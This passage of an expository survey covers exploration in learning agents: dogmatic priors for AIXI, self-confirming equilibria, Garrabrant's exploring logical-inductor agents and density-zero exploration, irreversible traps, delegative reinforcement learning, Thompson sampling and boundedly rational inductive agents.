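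The construction of a dogmatic prior starts with any computable policy π, any small number ε above 0, and an ordinary prior ξ. It defines an environment that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π. Once the agent departs from π, the reward is 0 forever, an outcome called hell. The dogmatic prior gives weight 1/2 to this hell environment and weight ε/2 to ξ. Rescaled to add up to one, the weights are 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε).

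As long as the agent follows π, both parts of the prior predict the same observations, so no observation changes their weights. Rewards and policy values are both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Departing from π is worth 0 in hell and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. Leike and Hutter prove that π's action is the only optimal one whenever the agent has followed π so far and the expected value under ξ of continuing to follow it is above ε.

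Suppose ε is 0.1 and π is the policy of always taking the 5. The agent gives hell a weight of about 0.91, so it values taking the 10 at no more than 0.09. Once it has learned the reward for taking the 5, it values that action at about 0.5, so it never takes the 10, which would have given a reward of 1. The weight on hell stays at 0.91 for the same reason that the rich trader's wealth stays at $990. *Musings on Exploration* also notes this resemblance.

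In a bandit problem, a dogmatic prior can make AIXI keep pulling any arm with a nonzero expected reward. In a task that rewards correctly predicting the next bit in a sequence, it can make AIXI follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing at random. In both cases, AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the truth, and it is wrong only about what would happen if it acted differently.

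*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the result from AIXI to any Bayesian mixture over the same class of environments. It gives each environment a twin that matches it as long as the agent follows π and leads to hell if the agent deviates. Leike and Hutter note an exception for ergodic Markov decision processes, in which the agent can always recover from a mistake. In these environments, the agent's policy approaches the best possible one if its planning horizon grows without limit.

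How seriously to take the dogmatic prior depends on how natural it is. Leike and Hutter call the programming language behind it unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. They considered requiring that programs get only slightly longer when translated between the chosen language and a reference language. But with ε at 0.1, programs from the ordinary language become at most four bits longer in the dogmatic one, and one would still have to decide which reference language is natural.

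*Musings on Exploration* doubts that such unfounded fears would matter much in practice. A physical law that punishes one action and has no other effects takes extra bits to describe, so a prior that favours short descriptions gives it less weight. Most real traps also leave evidence elsewhere. For example, an agent could learn about the danger of a full nuclear arsenal from small tests in uninhabited areas. This is a good reason to expect few unfounded fears under an ordinary prior, but it doesn't help an agent with a dogmatic prior, because the punishing law has a short description in that agent's programming language.

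### Wrong beliefs about other players

In game theory, the untested belief may be about what another player would do. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines a situation in which such beliefs can last. Each player's strategy must be a best response to that player's beliefs about the others, and those beliefs must be correct about everything that happens along the path of play, but they can be wrong about situations that never arise. The players can therefore repeat the game indefinitely without seeing anything that contradicts their beliefs. A Nash equilibrium is stricter, because each strategy must be a best response to the others' actual strategies, including their plans for situations that do not arise.

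For example, suppose a firm earns 5 a year by staying out of a market. Entering would earn it 10 if the established firm shared the market and 0 if the established firm started a price war. The established firm would in fact share, but the outsider expects a price war and stays out. It never learns that its belief is wrong, because the established firm has no entry to respond to. These strategies form a self-confirming equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, since the outsider would do better by entering.

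In *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, Fudenberg and Levine (2009) call such false beliefs "superstitions". They argue that superstitions also underlie the Lucas critique in economics, which warns that patterns observed under one government policy may not hold under another. A government that understands the effects of its current policy may still be wrong about the effects of one it has never tried.

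Ruling out these errors by placing conditions on beliefs has proved difficult. The 1993 work claimed that, under a condition called consistency and some other conditions, every self-confirming equilibrium has the same outcome as some Nash equilibrium. Kamada's *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium* (2010) disproved this with a counterexample.

### Whether the agent simply prefers the 5

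A 2026 sequence of forum posts on logical induction suggests that Garrabrant's agent has a strong preference for 5 and is not making a mistake. The inductor's algorithm gives more influence to traders that come early in its list. The sequence treats this order as an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to favour some hypotheses over others. If the bias is strong enough, the agent chooses 5 every day, and a utility function that ranks 10 above 5 does not describe its behaviour. Anyone who wants the agent to take 10 can reorder the traders.

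A companion post, *A case for LLMs as self predictors*, gives the wider theory behind this reading. It describes agents that have no utility or reward function and only make predictions, some of which come true because the agent makes them. A goal is a predicted outcome that depends on the agent's actions. In such an agent, a lasting bias towards "I will take the 5" would work much like a desire for the 5. According to the post, traders do not yet give a fully satisfying account of inductive biases.

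Garrabrant's agent, however, does have a utility function. He defines U_n as A_n/10, and the agent's program compares two expectations of U_n and acts on the higher one. We can therefore tell a preference from a mistake by correcting the expectation without changing the program. If the expected utility of taking 10 rose from 0.01 to 1, the agent would take 10 that day, whereas an agent that liked 5 for its own sake would still take 5. The market's figure of 0.01 is also false, since taking 10 yields a utility of 1 by definition.

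The sequence addresses the objection that it infers preferences only from behaviour. Its answer is that if preferences are a concept for predicting actions, there is nothing else to infer them from. But even by this standard, saying that Garrabrant's agent likes 5 works less well than saying that it wrongly thinks 10 is worthless. Both descriptions predict the same choice every day until the agent's expectation changes, and after that only the second predicts what the agent will do.

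Changing the order of the traders would fix this example, but choosing the right order requires knowing in advance that 10 is better. If the designer doesn't know which action is better, a new order may just replace one untested belief with another.

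## How occasional random actions correct the agent's expectations

An agent that sometimes takes each action can find out which is better without its designer having to know. But if the agent took the 10 on every hundredth day, the rich trader could bet honestly on those days and keep betting against the 10 on the other ninety-nine, when its bets would still be void. The agent would learn what the 10 is worth on scheduled days but still take the 5 on all the others. The agent therefore has to explore on days that no trader can predict, and a deterministic program has no source of randomness for choosing them.

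In 2020 Garrabrant presented a way around this, in which a program predicts its own output and does the opposite. He built up to an exploring agent through a series of short programs that run once a day and go left or right. Below, P_n(left) is the logical inductor's price on day n for the sentence "A_n = left".

### Doing the opposite of the prediction

The simplest program goes left if it thinks it probably won't, and otherwise goes right:

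```
A_n:
    if P_n(left) < 1/2, return left
    otherwise, return right
```

As n grows, P_n(left) approaches one half. To see why, suppose the price were below 49 cents on infinitely many days. On each of those days the program goes left, so a share that costs less than 49 cents pays $1. A trader could buy one share, wait for the proof of what the program did, collect more than 51 cents in profit, and repeat. It would never risk more than 49 cents at a time, and its profits would grow without limit. The definition of a logical inductor rules this out.

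If the price were above 51 cents on infinitely many days, a trader could sell a share on those days instead. The program would go right, the share would pay nothing, and the trader would keep the money. The same argument works for any margin, however small, so the price has to converge to 50 cents.

The threshold can be any rational number p between 0 and 1:

```
A_n:
    if P_n(left) < p, return left
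    otherwise, return right
```

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price then converges to p. They illustrate the case p = 0.8 with a friend who owns a brain scanner. The friend asks how likely it is that, at ten tomorrow morning, you will give this same claim a probability below 80 per cent. If you grow confident that the claim is true, it becomes false, and vice versa. The only stable belief is so close to 80 per cent that you can't tell whether the scanner will show it as above or below.

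The program is in the same position. Its price settles very close to 80 cents, slightly below on some days and slightly above on others. If the price seemed to be below 80 cents on more than 80 per cent of days, traders would buy and push it up, and if it seemed to be below on fewer, they would sell and push it down. So the program goes left about 80 per cent of the time, although nothing in its code is random.

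### How this differs from tossing a coin

Anyone with enough computing power to calculate the day's price precisely also knows what the program will do. The traders can't use this knowledge, because their orders have to change continuously with the price, whereas the program switches abruptly at the threshold. A trader can profit when the price stays a cent away from the threshold, but can't switch from a firm bet on left to a firm bet on right exactly where the program does.

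An inductor also learns to predict its own prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if the price of a sentence lies clearly inside some range, the inductor becomes almost certain that the price is in that range. But the theorem guarantees nothing for prices in a narrow margin at each end of the range, and the program keeps its price inside that margin. The inductor can therefore be almost sure that the price is about 50 cents and still have no idea whether the program will go left.

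This unpredictability is weaker than that of independent coin tosses. Over many tosses of a fair coin, the share of heads settles at one half, but the share of days on which the program goes left may never settle. The theory guarantees that p is a limit point of this share, meaning that the share comes arbitrarily close to p infinitely often, though it can drift away in between.

Garrabrant and colleagues show how such drifting could happen with a sequence of sentences in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in each block are either all true or all false, depending on whether a remote digit of π is even. A reasoner that can't compute those digits should give each sentence a probability of 50 per cent. But if the block of 10,000 is all true, at least 90 per cent of the sentences up to that point are true. If the next block, of 100,000, is all false, the share falls to 10 per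 cent or less, passing through 50 per cent without staying there. Garrabrant says that his program might similarly go left many times in a row.

This matters less for exploration than it might seem, because the limit-point guarantee also holds on any infinite subset of days that can be picked out efficiently, such as the even-numbered days. The program therefore can't reliably avoid going left on a subset that a trader could identify. A further theorem implies that the share does converge to p on days far enough apart for an efficient program to work out each result before the next one.

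### An agent that tries to win

The next program has a goal. Write W_n for the sentence "the agent wins on day n":

```
A_n:
    if P_n(W_n | left) > P_n(W_n | right), return left
    otherwise, return right
```

In Garrabrant's example, an agent plays a game in which going left always wins and going right wins half the time. The agent ought to go left, but whether it does depends on the inductor's estimates. If the inductor puts the chance of winning at about 0 for left and about one half for right, the agent always goes right and never tests its estimate for left, just as the earlier agent never tested the value of the 10.

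Garrabrant's remedy is to put the self-prediction method in front of the comparison, with a small threshold ε:

```
A_n:
    if P_n(left) < ε, return left
    if P_n(right) < ε, return right
    if P_n(W_n | left) > P_n(W_n | right), return left
    otherwise, return right
```

The first two lines are the exploration step, which makes the agent take any action it is too confident it won't take, regardless of the outcome it expects. With a fixed ε, this is epsilon-exploration. The table shows what the agent does at various invented prices when ε is 0.1.

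| P(left) | P(win given left) | P(win given right) | What decides | Agent goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.50 | exploration, since left is below 0.1 | left |
| 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.50 | comparison | right |
| 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.50 | comparison | left |
| 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.50 | exploration, since right is below 0.1 | right |

Suppose the agent starts with the false belief that left always loses. The comparison favours right, so the agent goes left only when the price of left is below 10 cents. This is the earlier biased program with p = 0.1, which goes left in about a tenth of cases. Each time it goes left, it wins, and the traders who bet that it would lose have to pay. Once they have lost enough money, the estimate for left rises above one half and the comparison favours left.

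From then on, the agent goes right only when the price of right is below 10 cents, which happens about a tenth of the time, and otherwise goes left. In general, the probability of going left approaches 1 − ε. With ε at 0.1, the agent wins about 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the agent stuck on the right.

The correction can also be seen in the formula for conditional probability, which divides the price of "the agent goes left and wins" by the price of "the agent goes left". Since left always wins, these sentences are either both true or both false each day. As the inductor learns this, the difference between their prices shrinks to 0. Exploration also keeps the price of "the agent goes left" from staying below ε, so dividing by it can't magnify the remaining difference much. If ε is 0.1 and the two prices differ by a tenth of a cent, their ratio is within about 1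 per cent of 1. According to *Musings on Exploration*, the error in a conditional estimate is generally proportional to one over the probability of the condition, a factor that exploration limits to about 1/ε.

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes epsilon-exploration as the learning agent's version of the chicken rule, but the two work differently. The chicken rule protects a proof-based agent without ever firing, whereas exploration has to actually happen, because otherwise the false bets would be void. When a listener suggested that the agent only pretends it will sometimes take the unlikely action, Garrabrant answered that it really does take it, with probability ε.

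### Copying what a winner would have done

Garrabrant's last program keeps the exploration step but replaces the comparison. It supposes that it has won, asks how likely it is to have gone left in that case, and then goes left with that probability. One way to write this uses the biased program again, with the conditional probability as the threshold:

```
A_n:
    if P_n(left) < ε, return left
    if P_n(right) < ε, return right
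    if P_n(left) < P_n(left | W_n), return left
    otherwise, return right
```

Copying a distribution seems gentler than picking the best action. Suppose the agent expects to go left half the time. In 100 rounds, it would win all 50 in which it went left and 25 of the 50 in which it went right, so two thirds of its wins would come from going left. Copying that distribution raises its probability of going left to 2/3, and repeating the process raises it to 4/5 and then 8/9. The agent appears to approach certainty gradually.

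But the program has to copy a prediction about its output on the same day. If it predicted that it would go left with probability 2/3 and then went left with probability 4/5, the prediction would be wrong and traders could profit from the gap. A prediction is stable only if copying leaves it unchanged. If x is the probability of going left, the agent wins with probability x + (1 − x)/2, and the condition for stability is

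x = x / (x + (1 − x)/2) = 2x / (1 + x).

The only solutions are 0 and 1, and the exploration step excludes both by keeping x between ε and 1 − ε. In that range, 2x/(1 + x) is always greater than x, so the agent keeps going left until the exploration step stops it at 1 − ε. The agent with the explicit comparison also ended up there.

The last two programs would make the same choice from the same prices in other games too, as long as the inductor's prices obey the laws of probability. This is because, by Bayes' theorem, winning is evidence of having gone left exactly when the agent is more likely to win by going left than by going right. When asked whether copying would converge more slowly, Garrabrant guessed that the difference would be small and would come mainly from the inductor needing longer to learn about a more complicated program.

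### The two bills again

For the five-and-ten problem, the exploring agent looks like this:

```
A_n:
    if P_n(A_n = 5) < ε, return 5
    if P_n(A_n = 10) < ε, return 10
    if E_n[U_n | A_n = 5] > E_n[U_n | A_n = 10], return 5
    otherwise, return 10
```

In the earlier example, where the agent's utility is also a tenth of the amount it takes, a rich trader with $990 kept the expected utility of taking the 10 at 0.01. If the trader tried this against the exploring agent, it would lose everything the first time the agent took the 10 at random.

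The rich trader could last longer by being more careful. The agent expects 0.5 from the 5, so the trader only has to keep the price of contracts about the 10 at 49 cents. The other traders' $10 then buys about 20 contracts. When the agent takes the 10, each contract pays $1, and the rich trader loses about $10 instead of $990. But the other traders have about $20 to bet next time. The table continues the example, with amounts rounded to the nearest dollar and any other bets ignored.

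| Times the agent has explored the 10 | Other traders' money | Rich trader's money | Price of contracts about the 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 | $990 | $0.49 |
| 1 | $20 | $980 | $0.49 |
| 2 | $42 | $958 | $0.49 |
| 3 | $85 | $915 | $0.49 |
| 4 | $173 | $827 | $0.49 |
| 5 | $354 | $646 | $0.49 |
| 6 | $722 | $278 | $0.72 |

After six explorations, the rich trader can't cover enough contracts to hold the price below 50 cents. The price rises to 72 cents, and the agent takes the 10 by choice. If the rich trader had started with about twice as much money, it would have lasted only one more exploration, because the other traders' money roughly doubles with each one.

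The trader might instead try to prevent exploration by buying shares in "A_n = 10" to keep their price above ε. The agent would then take the 5, and the shares would pay nothing. With a fixed ε, the trader would lose at least ε on every share it bought and eventually run out of money. If ε shrank over time, the trader could become able to afford this indefinitely, so the rate at which exploration declines must be chosen carefully.

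*Density Zero Exploration*, a forum post presenting an idea of Garrabrant's, gives the general reason a fixed ε works. The agent takes each action infinitely many times whatever the traders do, so no trader can make a good action look bad every time without losing all its money.

Garrabrant's exact claim is that the lower density of taking the 5 is at most ε. In symbols:

lim inf (N → ∞) of (number of days n ≤ N on which A_n = 5) / N ≤ ε

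For each N, the fraction is the share of the first N days on which the agent takes the 5. If ε is 0.05, the claim implies that this share falls below 5.1 per cent infinitely often, and likewise for any other threshold above 5 per cent. The claim does not imply that the share stays below the threshold, since the exploration might come in long runs, nor does it give a day by which the agent will have corrected its expectations.

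In Garrabrant's informal summary, the agent takes the 10 in all but about an ε share of cases. Its average utility is then 1 − ε/2, or 0.975 if ε is 0.05, while the agent stuck on the 5 gets 0.5. The loss of 0.025 persists as long as ε stays fixed.

### Knowing what one will do and knowing what would follow

The exploring agent learns how often it takes each action and what happens when it does. It observes its own choice every day, but it observes an action's result only on days when it takes that action. Suppose ε is 0.05 and the agent has already settled on taking the 10. Over the next 1,000 days, it will observe its choice 1,000 times but the result of taking the 5 only about 50 times.

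Although the agent stuck on the 5 predicted its own choices very well, it was very bad at predicting what the 10 would yield. The exploration step improves its predictions of results by making it take any action it becomes too sure it won't take. This limits the agent's self-knowledge, so in the long run it can't be more than about 1 − ε sure of what it will do, because any greater confidence would make it do something else.

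A later paper, *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023), makes testing part of the definition of rationality instead of adding it to an agent's program. It requires a rational agent to test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often, and shows that such an agent learns to value a pseudorandom lottery at its expected reward. In Garrabrant's game, going right is such a lottery, with an expected reward of half a win.

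### Learning from simpler versions of oneself

So far the agent has faced the same choice every day. In the original five-and-ten problem, it chooses only once, so exploring seems to come too late to teach it anything.

The agents A_1, A_2, A_3 and so on can be separate agents that each face a single decision, with later ones having more computing power, rather than one agent on successive days. All of them are deterministic programs, so what A_1 does and what utility it gets are mathematical facts that a much more powerful agent can work out, even if nobody ever built or ran A_1. According to *Two Major Obstacles*, an agent considering an unusual action then has data on what happened when simpler versions of itself explored that action.

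A comment on *Musings on Exploration* points out that an agent with a brain of size 10^1000 can learn how choosing between the $5 and $10 bills affects its utility by simulating an agent with a brain of size 10^999 making the same choice. Agents therefore learn mostly from exploration by simpler agents. The post's author replies that this doesn't reduce the amount of exploration, because the whole sequence of agents still contains infinitely many exploration steps. If ε is 0.01, about one agent in a hundred explores by taking the $5, and that is the only choice that agent will ever make.

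Studying simpler agents is not enough if none of them took the action in question. In *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, Benson-Tilsen describes a scheme in which each agent chooses once and learns by computing what its predecessors did. (A Garrabrant inductor is another name for a logical inductor.) The traders receive a possible action as an extra input and predict what the world would be like if the agent took it. The agent scores their predictions for the actions its predecessors took, then chooses its own action using their predictions for each option. Benson-Tilsen expects this scheme to suffer from spurious counterfactuals. It has no exploration step, so a trader can make false predictions about an action that no predecessor took without lowering its score.

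Learning from simpler agents also assumes that the pattern in their results continues in the present problem. If the $10 bill was genuine for every simpler agent but is counterfeit this time, their experience is misleading. Unlike a repeated agent, an agent that chooses only once can't recover from such a mistake, and the inductor's long-run guarantees don't help it much.

The result of an action also must not depend on how the simpler agents differ from the present one. They have less computing power, and those that took the unusual action may have done so only because of their exploration step. Neither difference should matter for the two bills, since a $10 bill is worth $10 to any agent that takes it, whatever the reason. But these differences can matter a great deal if the outcome depends on someone else's prediction of the agent's choice.

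## How often to explore, and what exploration costs

With a fixed ε, the agent choosing between the two bills never stops losing utility to exploration. It could cut this loss by exploring less as time goes on, but then traders with false beliefs would lose money less often. Garrabrant wants a schedule under which the agent explores enough to bankrupt any trader that keeps betting against a good action, but so little that the average loss from exploring shrinks to zero.

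### Why simple schedules fail

The agent explores on day n with probability ε_n, and we assume for now that the days are independent. The expected number of explorations is the sum of the ε_n. If this sum is infinite, the agent explores infinitely often with probability 1. If it is finite, the agent eventually stops exploring with probability 1. The table compares three schedules for an agent that has settled on the 10 and explores by taking the 5.

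| ε_n | Expected explorations in 1,000 days | In a million days | Forever | Average daily loss in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50 | 50,000 | infinite | 0.025 |
| 2^−n | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/n | 7.5 | 14.4 | infinite | 0 |

An agent that explores at rate 2^−n explores too little, so a trader with enough money can cover its losses on a few bets and make a good action look bad from then on. A rate of 1/n seems to give enough exploration, because its sum grows without limit, and the rate still falls to zero.

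But some days may matter more than others. Suppose the important decisions fall on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and a trader makes false bets only on those days. The agent explores on those days with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to only 1. If the trader waits until day 1,024 to start betting, its expected number of lost bets is 1/512, so it has about a 99.8 per cent chance of never losing a bet.

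A slower decline doesn't help, because the trader can choose sparser days. If ε_n is 1/log₂ n, the trader can bet on days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, each the square of the one before, and the exploration probabilities are again 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. A trader can do the same with any rate that shrinks to zero, provided it can calculate the rate. It can bet on the first day the rate is below 1/2, then on a later day when the rate is below 1/4, and so on. The expected number of explorations on the days it picks is at most 1.

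Garrabrant describes how traders could even stop all exploration on such days in the game where going left always wins. A rich trader holds the expected utility of going left at 0. Another trader buys shares in "the agent goes left" to keep their price just above ε_n, so the exploration step doesn't fire. The shares pay nothing, but their price falls so quickly from one chosen day to the next that the trader's total loss is finite. A third trader makes going right look slightly better than 0, also at a finite total cost. The agent then never goes left on those days.

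### Density-zero exploration

Traders in a logical inductor must be efficient, so they can bet only on sets of days that an efficient program can pick out. Garrabrant's solution, density-zero exploration, makes sure the agent explores enough on each of these sets.

The agent's designer gives every efficiently computable infinite set of days X a positive weight p(X), with the weights adding up to 1. One way to do this is to assign probabilities to programs that provably run in polynomial time. On the kth day in X, the set contributes p(X)/k to the probability of exploring. The total for day n is

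ε_n = Σ p(X) × X_n,

where the sum runs over all the sets, and X_n is 1/k if day n is the kth day in X and 0 if day n is not in X.

For example, suppose the set of all days has weight 1/2 and the powers of two, starting from 2, have weight 1/4. Day 1,023 gets 0.5/1,023, or about 0.0005, from the set of all days. Day 1,024 gets about the same from that set, plus 0.25/10, or 0.025, because it is the tenth power of two. The agent is about fifty times as likely to explore on day 1,024, ignoring the sets that share the remaining weight.

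The schedule explores enough because the expected number of explorations on the days in X is at least

p(X) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …),

which is infinite for every X. A trader that bets against a good action on all the days in X therefore keeps losing money.

The rate also shrinks to zero. To show that it eventually falls below 0.01, for example, we can choose finitely many sets with a total weight above 0.995. The other sets together never contribute more than 0.005. Each chosen set's contribution shrinks to zero as k grows, so from some day on the chosen sets together also contribute less than 0.005.

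The argument that every shrinking rate fails on some sparse set of days works only if a trader can calculate the rate, and no efficient trader can calculate this one. If one could, the sparse days it picked would form an efficiently computable set, on which the expected number of explorations is infinite by construction. The agent therefore needs more computing time than any of the traders it has to guard against.

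The guarantee can take a very long time to have any effect. With a weight of 1/4, the expected number of explorations on days that are powers of two reaches one at the 31st such day, around day 2 billion. It reaches ten after about 10^17 such days.

### When results arrive late

A deterministic agent does not randomize, so one still has to prove that it explores as often as we would expect from these sums. The natural proof uses a trader that sells shares in "the agent explores on day n". Suppose the agent explored only finitely often on the days in X. The price of these shares would stay near p(X)/k or higher, because a lower price would trigger the exploration step. By selling one share on each day in X, the trader would collect an infinite amount and pay out only finitely often. A logical inductor does not allow this, so the agent must explore infinitely often on X.

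The proof has a gap if the trader has to wait a long time to find out whether the agent explored. If it keeps selling in the meantime, its possible debts grow without limit, so it does not count as exploiting the market. If it waits for each result before selling again, it may miss most of the days. Suppose it can sell only on the 1st, 2nd, 4th, 8th and so on of the days in X. It then collects a finite total of p(X) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 2p(X). With a fixed ε, waiting would do no harm, because every sale would bring in at least ε.

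An assumption about feedback closes the gap. There must be a sequence of days f(1), f(2), ... where each f(n) is greater than n and computable in time polynomial in f(n). The result for day f(n) must also arrive within a number of days at most proportional to f(n + 1). Garrabrant and colleagues likewise rely on good feedback to show that an inductor's probabilities are unbiased.

If X contains such a sequence, its days form an efficiently computable set of their own. This set has its own weight, and its days are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, so their contributions add up to infinity. The trader can profit on these days without unlimited debt, which proves that the agent explores infinitely often on them and therefore on X. Without the assumption, the agent may still explore infinitely often, but this proof does not show it.

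### Why estimates for rare actions stay poor

An agent that explores less has fewer results to learn from. Under the schedule 1/n, it tries the neglected action about 14 times in a million days, on average. If that action wins half the time, the agent's estimate of the chance of winning after 14 tries is typically off by 0.5/√14, or about 13 percentage points. With ε fixed at 0.05, the agent would have about 50,000 results and a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points.

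Even if payoffs are not random, an agent with limited computing power can make large errors about rare actions. *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) studies algorithms that estimate answers they lack the time to compute. Such an algorithm is optimal if no other polynomial-time algorithm has a noticeably smaller average squared error.

Kosoy proves that dividing one optimal algorithm's estimate by another's, and cutting off the result at the largest and smallest possible values, gives an optimal estimate of a quantity when a condition holds. The first algorithm estimates the quantity, counted as 0 whenever the condition fails, and the second estimates whether the condition holds. The allowance for error grows by a factor of 1/P(condition), so it is a thousand times as large for an action that the agent takes one time in a thousand.

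The allowance has to grow as an action gets rarer, because errors about rare actions add little to the average. If the agent takes an action with probability α and misjudges its value by e, this adds αe² to the average squared error. An average squared error of δ therefore allows an error of up to √(δ/α) about that action. Kosoy's bound on calibration, which is how well estimates match the actual averages, has the same form. The table uses a made-up δ of 0.0001.

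| Probability of taking the action | Possible error in its estimated value |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 0.001 | 0.32 |
| 0.0001 | 1.00 |

The utilities of the two bills differ by 0.5. With this δ, an error could reverse their order if the agent takes either bill on fewer than about one day in 2,500. If the agent explores less and less, the bound guarantees better estimates only if δ falls faster than the exploration rate.

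### Actions that cannot be undone

So far, a bad choice has reduced only that day's utility. Suppose instead that one action destroys all future value, and that the agent explores it with probability ε_n on day n. If ε_n is always 0.01, the agent has about 1 chance in 23,000 of surviving 1,000 days. If ε_n is 1/(n + 1), it has 1 chance in 1,001, and its chance of surviving forever is zero. If ε_n is 2^−n, it has about a 29 per cent chance of surviving forever, but only because it eventually stops exploring.

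The infinite sum that bankrupts the false trader therefore also makes disaster certain, even when exploration has density zero. *Musings on Exploration* presents this as the real objection to exploration steps, and gives the examples of launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downward near the ground and overwriting one's own source code with random bits. It also notes that the usual decision problems for logical inductors cannot represent such actions, because they score each day separately.

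Methods other than random exploration also have trouble with these actions. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, defines a trap as a state that, once entered, makes regret grow at least in proportion to time. Consider an agent with two actions, a and b. In one environment, a always gives a reward of 1, while taking b even once leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In another, a and b are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in has no safe way to find out, and whatever it does, its regret grows in proportion to time in at least one of the two.

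Researchers usually avoid the problem by assuming there are no traps, or by dividing time into episodes. Some episodic methods reset the environment after each episode, and others ignore earlier mistakes when scoring the agent in later episodes. Kosoy objects that neither approach suits a spaceship or a surgical operation, unless the agent can make its fatal mistakes in a sufficiently accurate simulation.

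Whether something counts as a trap also depends on how one describes the agent's uncertainty. A reply under *Musings on Exploration* describes an action that leads to heaven with probability 70 per cent and to hell otherwise, when the only alternative has even odds. An agent that treats this as a single random environment should take the 70 per cent chance and faces no trap, but it does face one if it treats each possible result as a separate environment. The reply concludes that nobody can design an agent that will almost certainly survive every trap, but that designers can aim for one that acts as well as possible given their beliefs.

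### Delegating to an adviser

In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can let an adviser act in its place, and it then sees which action the adviser took and what state followed. The method assumes that the adviser never enters a trap and that, in every state, the adviser has at least a small probability of taking an action that is best in the long run.

With such an adviser, the agent needs to delegate only once in the example with actions a and b. The adviser takes only a if b is fatal and only b if a is fatal, so the agent learns which action is safe by seeing which one the adviser takes.

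Kosoy's algorithm works in a similar way when there are many hypotheses. Each hypothesis describes the environment and the adviser's behaviour, and the agent starts by giving them all equal probability. At the start of each time interval, it picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and plans to follow the best policy for it. The agent takes each planned action itself if every hypothesis it still considers gives the adviser some chance of taking that action, and otherwise it delegates to the adviser. It updates its beliefs after every result and discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold.

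The guarantee depends on how far ahead the agent looks. If a reward n steps ahead counts γ^n times as much as one now, the agent's horizon is about H = 1/(1 − γ) steps. Kosoy proves that the average reward the agent loses is at most proportional to H^(−1/4), and that the number of delegations grows roughly as H^(1/4). When the horizon lengthens from 10,000 steps to 100 million, the agent may need ten times as many delegations, while the bound on its average loss falls to a tenth.

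The adviser can be much worse than the agent will eventually become. If no action is dangerous, even an adviser that acts at random meets the requirements, and an agent that always delegated to it would do badly. But the adviser must never enter a trap, and a human may find traps hard to avoid in an unfamiliar situation. The proof also covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions, and someone has to set the algorithm's parameters in advance for a particular horizon.

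### Optimism, value of information and Thompson sampling

An exploration step takes an action regardless of what the agent believes about it. Other methods use those beliefs to decide what to try.

An optimistic agent deliberately overestimates actions it has rarely or never taken, and lowers its estimates as results come in. If it starts by expecting 2 from each bill, it soon takes both and learns that they yield 0.5 and 1. An estimate that is too high leads the agent to test it, unlike one that is too low. *Musings on Exploration* describes an algorithm that combines optimism with regularly taking neglected actions, at a rate that falls much as in density-zero exploration. But optimism leads an agent into traps, because untried actions look attractive even if they are fatal.

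An agent can also calculate the value of information, which is how much more reward it expects later because of what it learns now. Suppose it has 100 days left, knows that the 5 yields 0.5, and believes that the 10 yields 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 with probability 0.9. Trying the 10 once lowers its expected reward that day by 0.4, but gives it a 10 per cent chance of gaining an extra 0.5 on each of the other 99 days. The expected gain over those days is 4.95, so the agent tries the 10.

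Now suppose the agent thinks that if the 10 is bad, taking it once will also reduce all later rewards to 0. Trying the 10 then has an expected total of 10, compared with 50 for always taking the 5, so the agent never tries the 10. This is sensible if the danger is real, but if it is imaginary, the agent has the same problem as AIXI with Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, since AIXI also explores only when it expects the information to increase its reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* adds that changing the prior does not fully solve this, because no prior that gives every environment a positive weight makes such an agent explore enough to approach the best possible performance in all of them.

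In Thompson sampling, the agent picks a hypothesis at random, with probability equal to its current belief in it, and for a while follows the policy that would be best if the hypothesis were true. It then updates its beliefs and picks again. With the beliefs in the example, it picks the hypothesis that favours the 10 about one time in ten. When it does, it soon finds out if the danger is imaginary, but loses everything if the danger is real. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* mentions Thompson sampling as a way to ease the problems that bad priors cause for AIXI.

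*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves that the expected gap between the value of the agent's policy and the best possible value shrinks to zero. The proof covers any countable class of environments, including those with traps, because it compares policies from whatever situation the agent has reached. In a state where the reward is 0 forever, all policies are equally good, so an agent that has trapped itself there counts as optimal. Regret includes the reward the agent lost by entering that state, and the paper shows that average regret shrinks to zero only if the agent can recover from its mistakes.

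Thompson sampling can also take much less computation than finding the policy with the highest expected reward over the agent's whole future. According to a reply under *Musings on Exploration*, an agent with finitely many hypotheses about finite environments can sample in polynomial time but probably can't find that policy in polynomial time.

### Agents that test promises

Oesterheld and colleagues call an agent that meets their definition of rationality a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA. Each day, the agent chooses an option and estimates the reward it will get, on a scale from 0 to 1. A hypothesis also names an option, called its recommendation, and a reward, called its promise. The agent tests a hypothesis by following its recommendation. The hypothesis's record is the sum, over its tests, of the actual reward minus the promised reward.

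A BRIA has to meet two conditions:

- **No overestimation.** In the long run, the agent's average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate on infinitely many days, its record on those days must fall towards minus infinity.

The agent may therefore keep rejecting a hypothesis that makes an attractive promise only if it keeps testing that hypothesis and the hypothesis keeps falling short. It need not test a hypothesis that promises less than the agent already expects.

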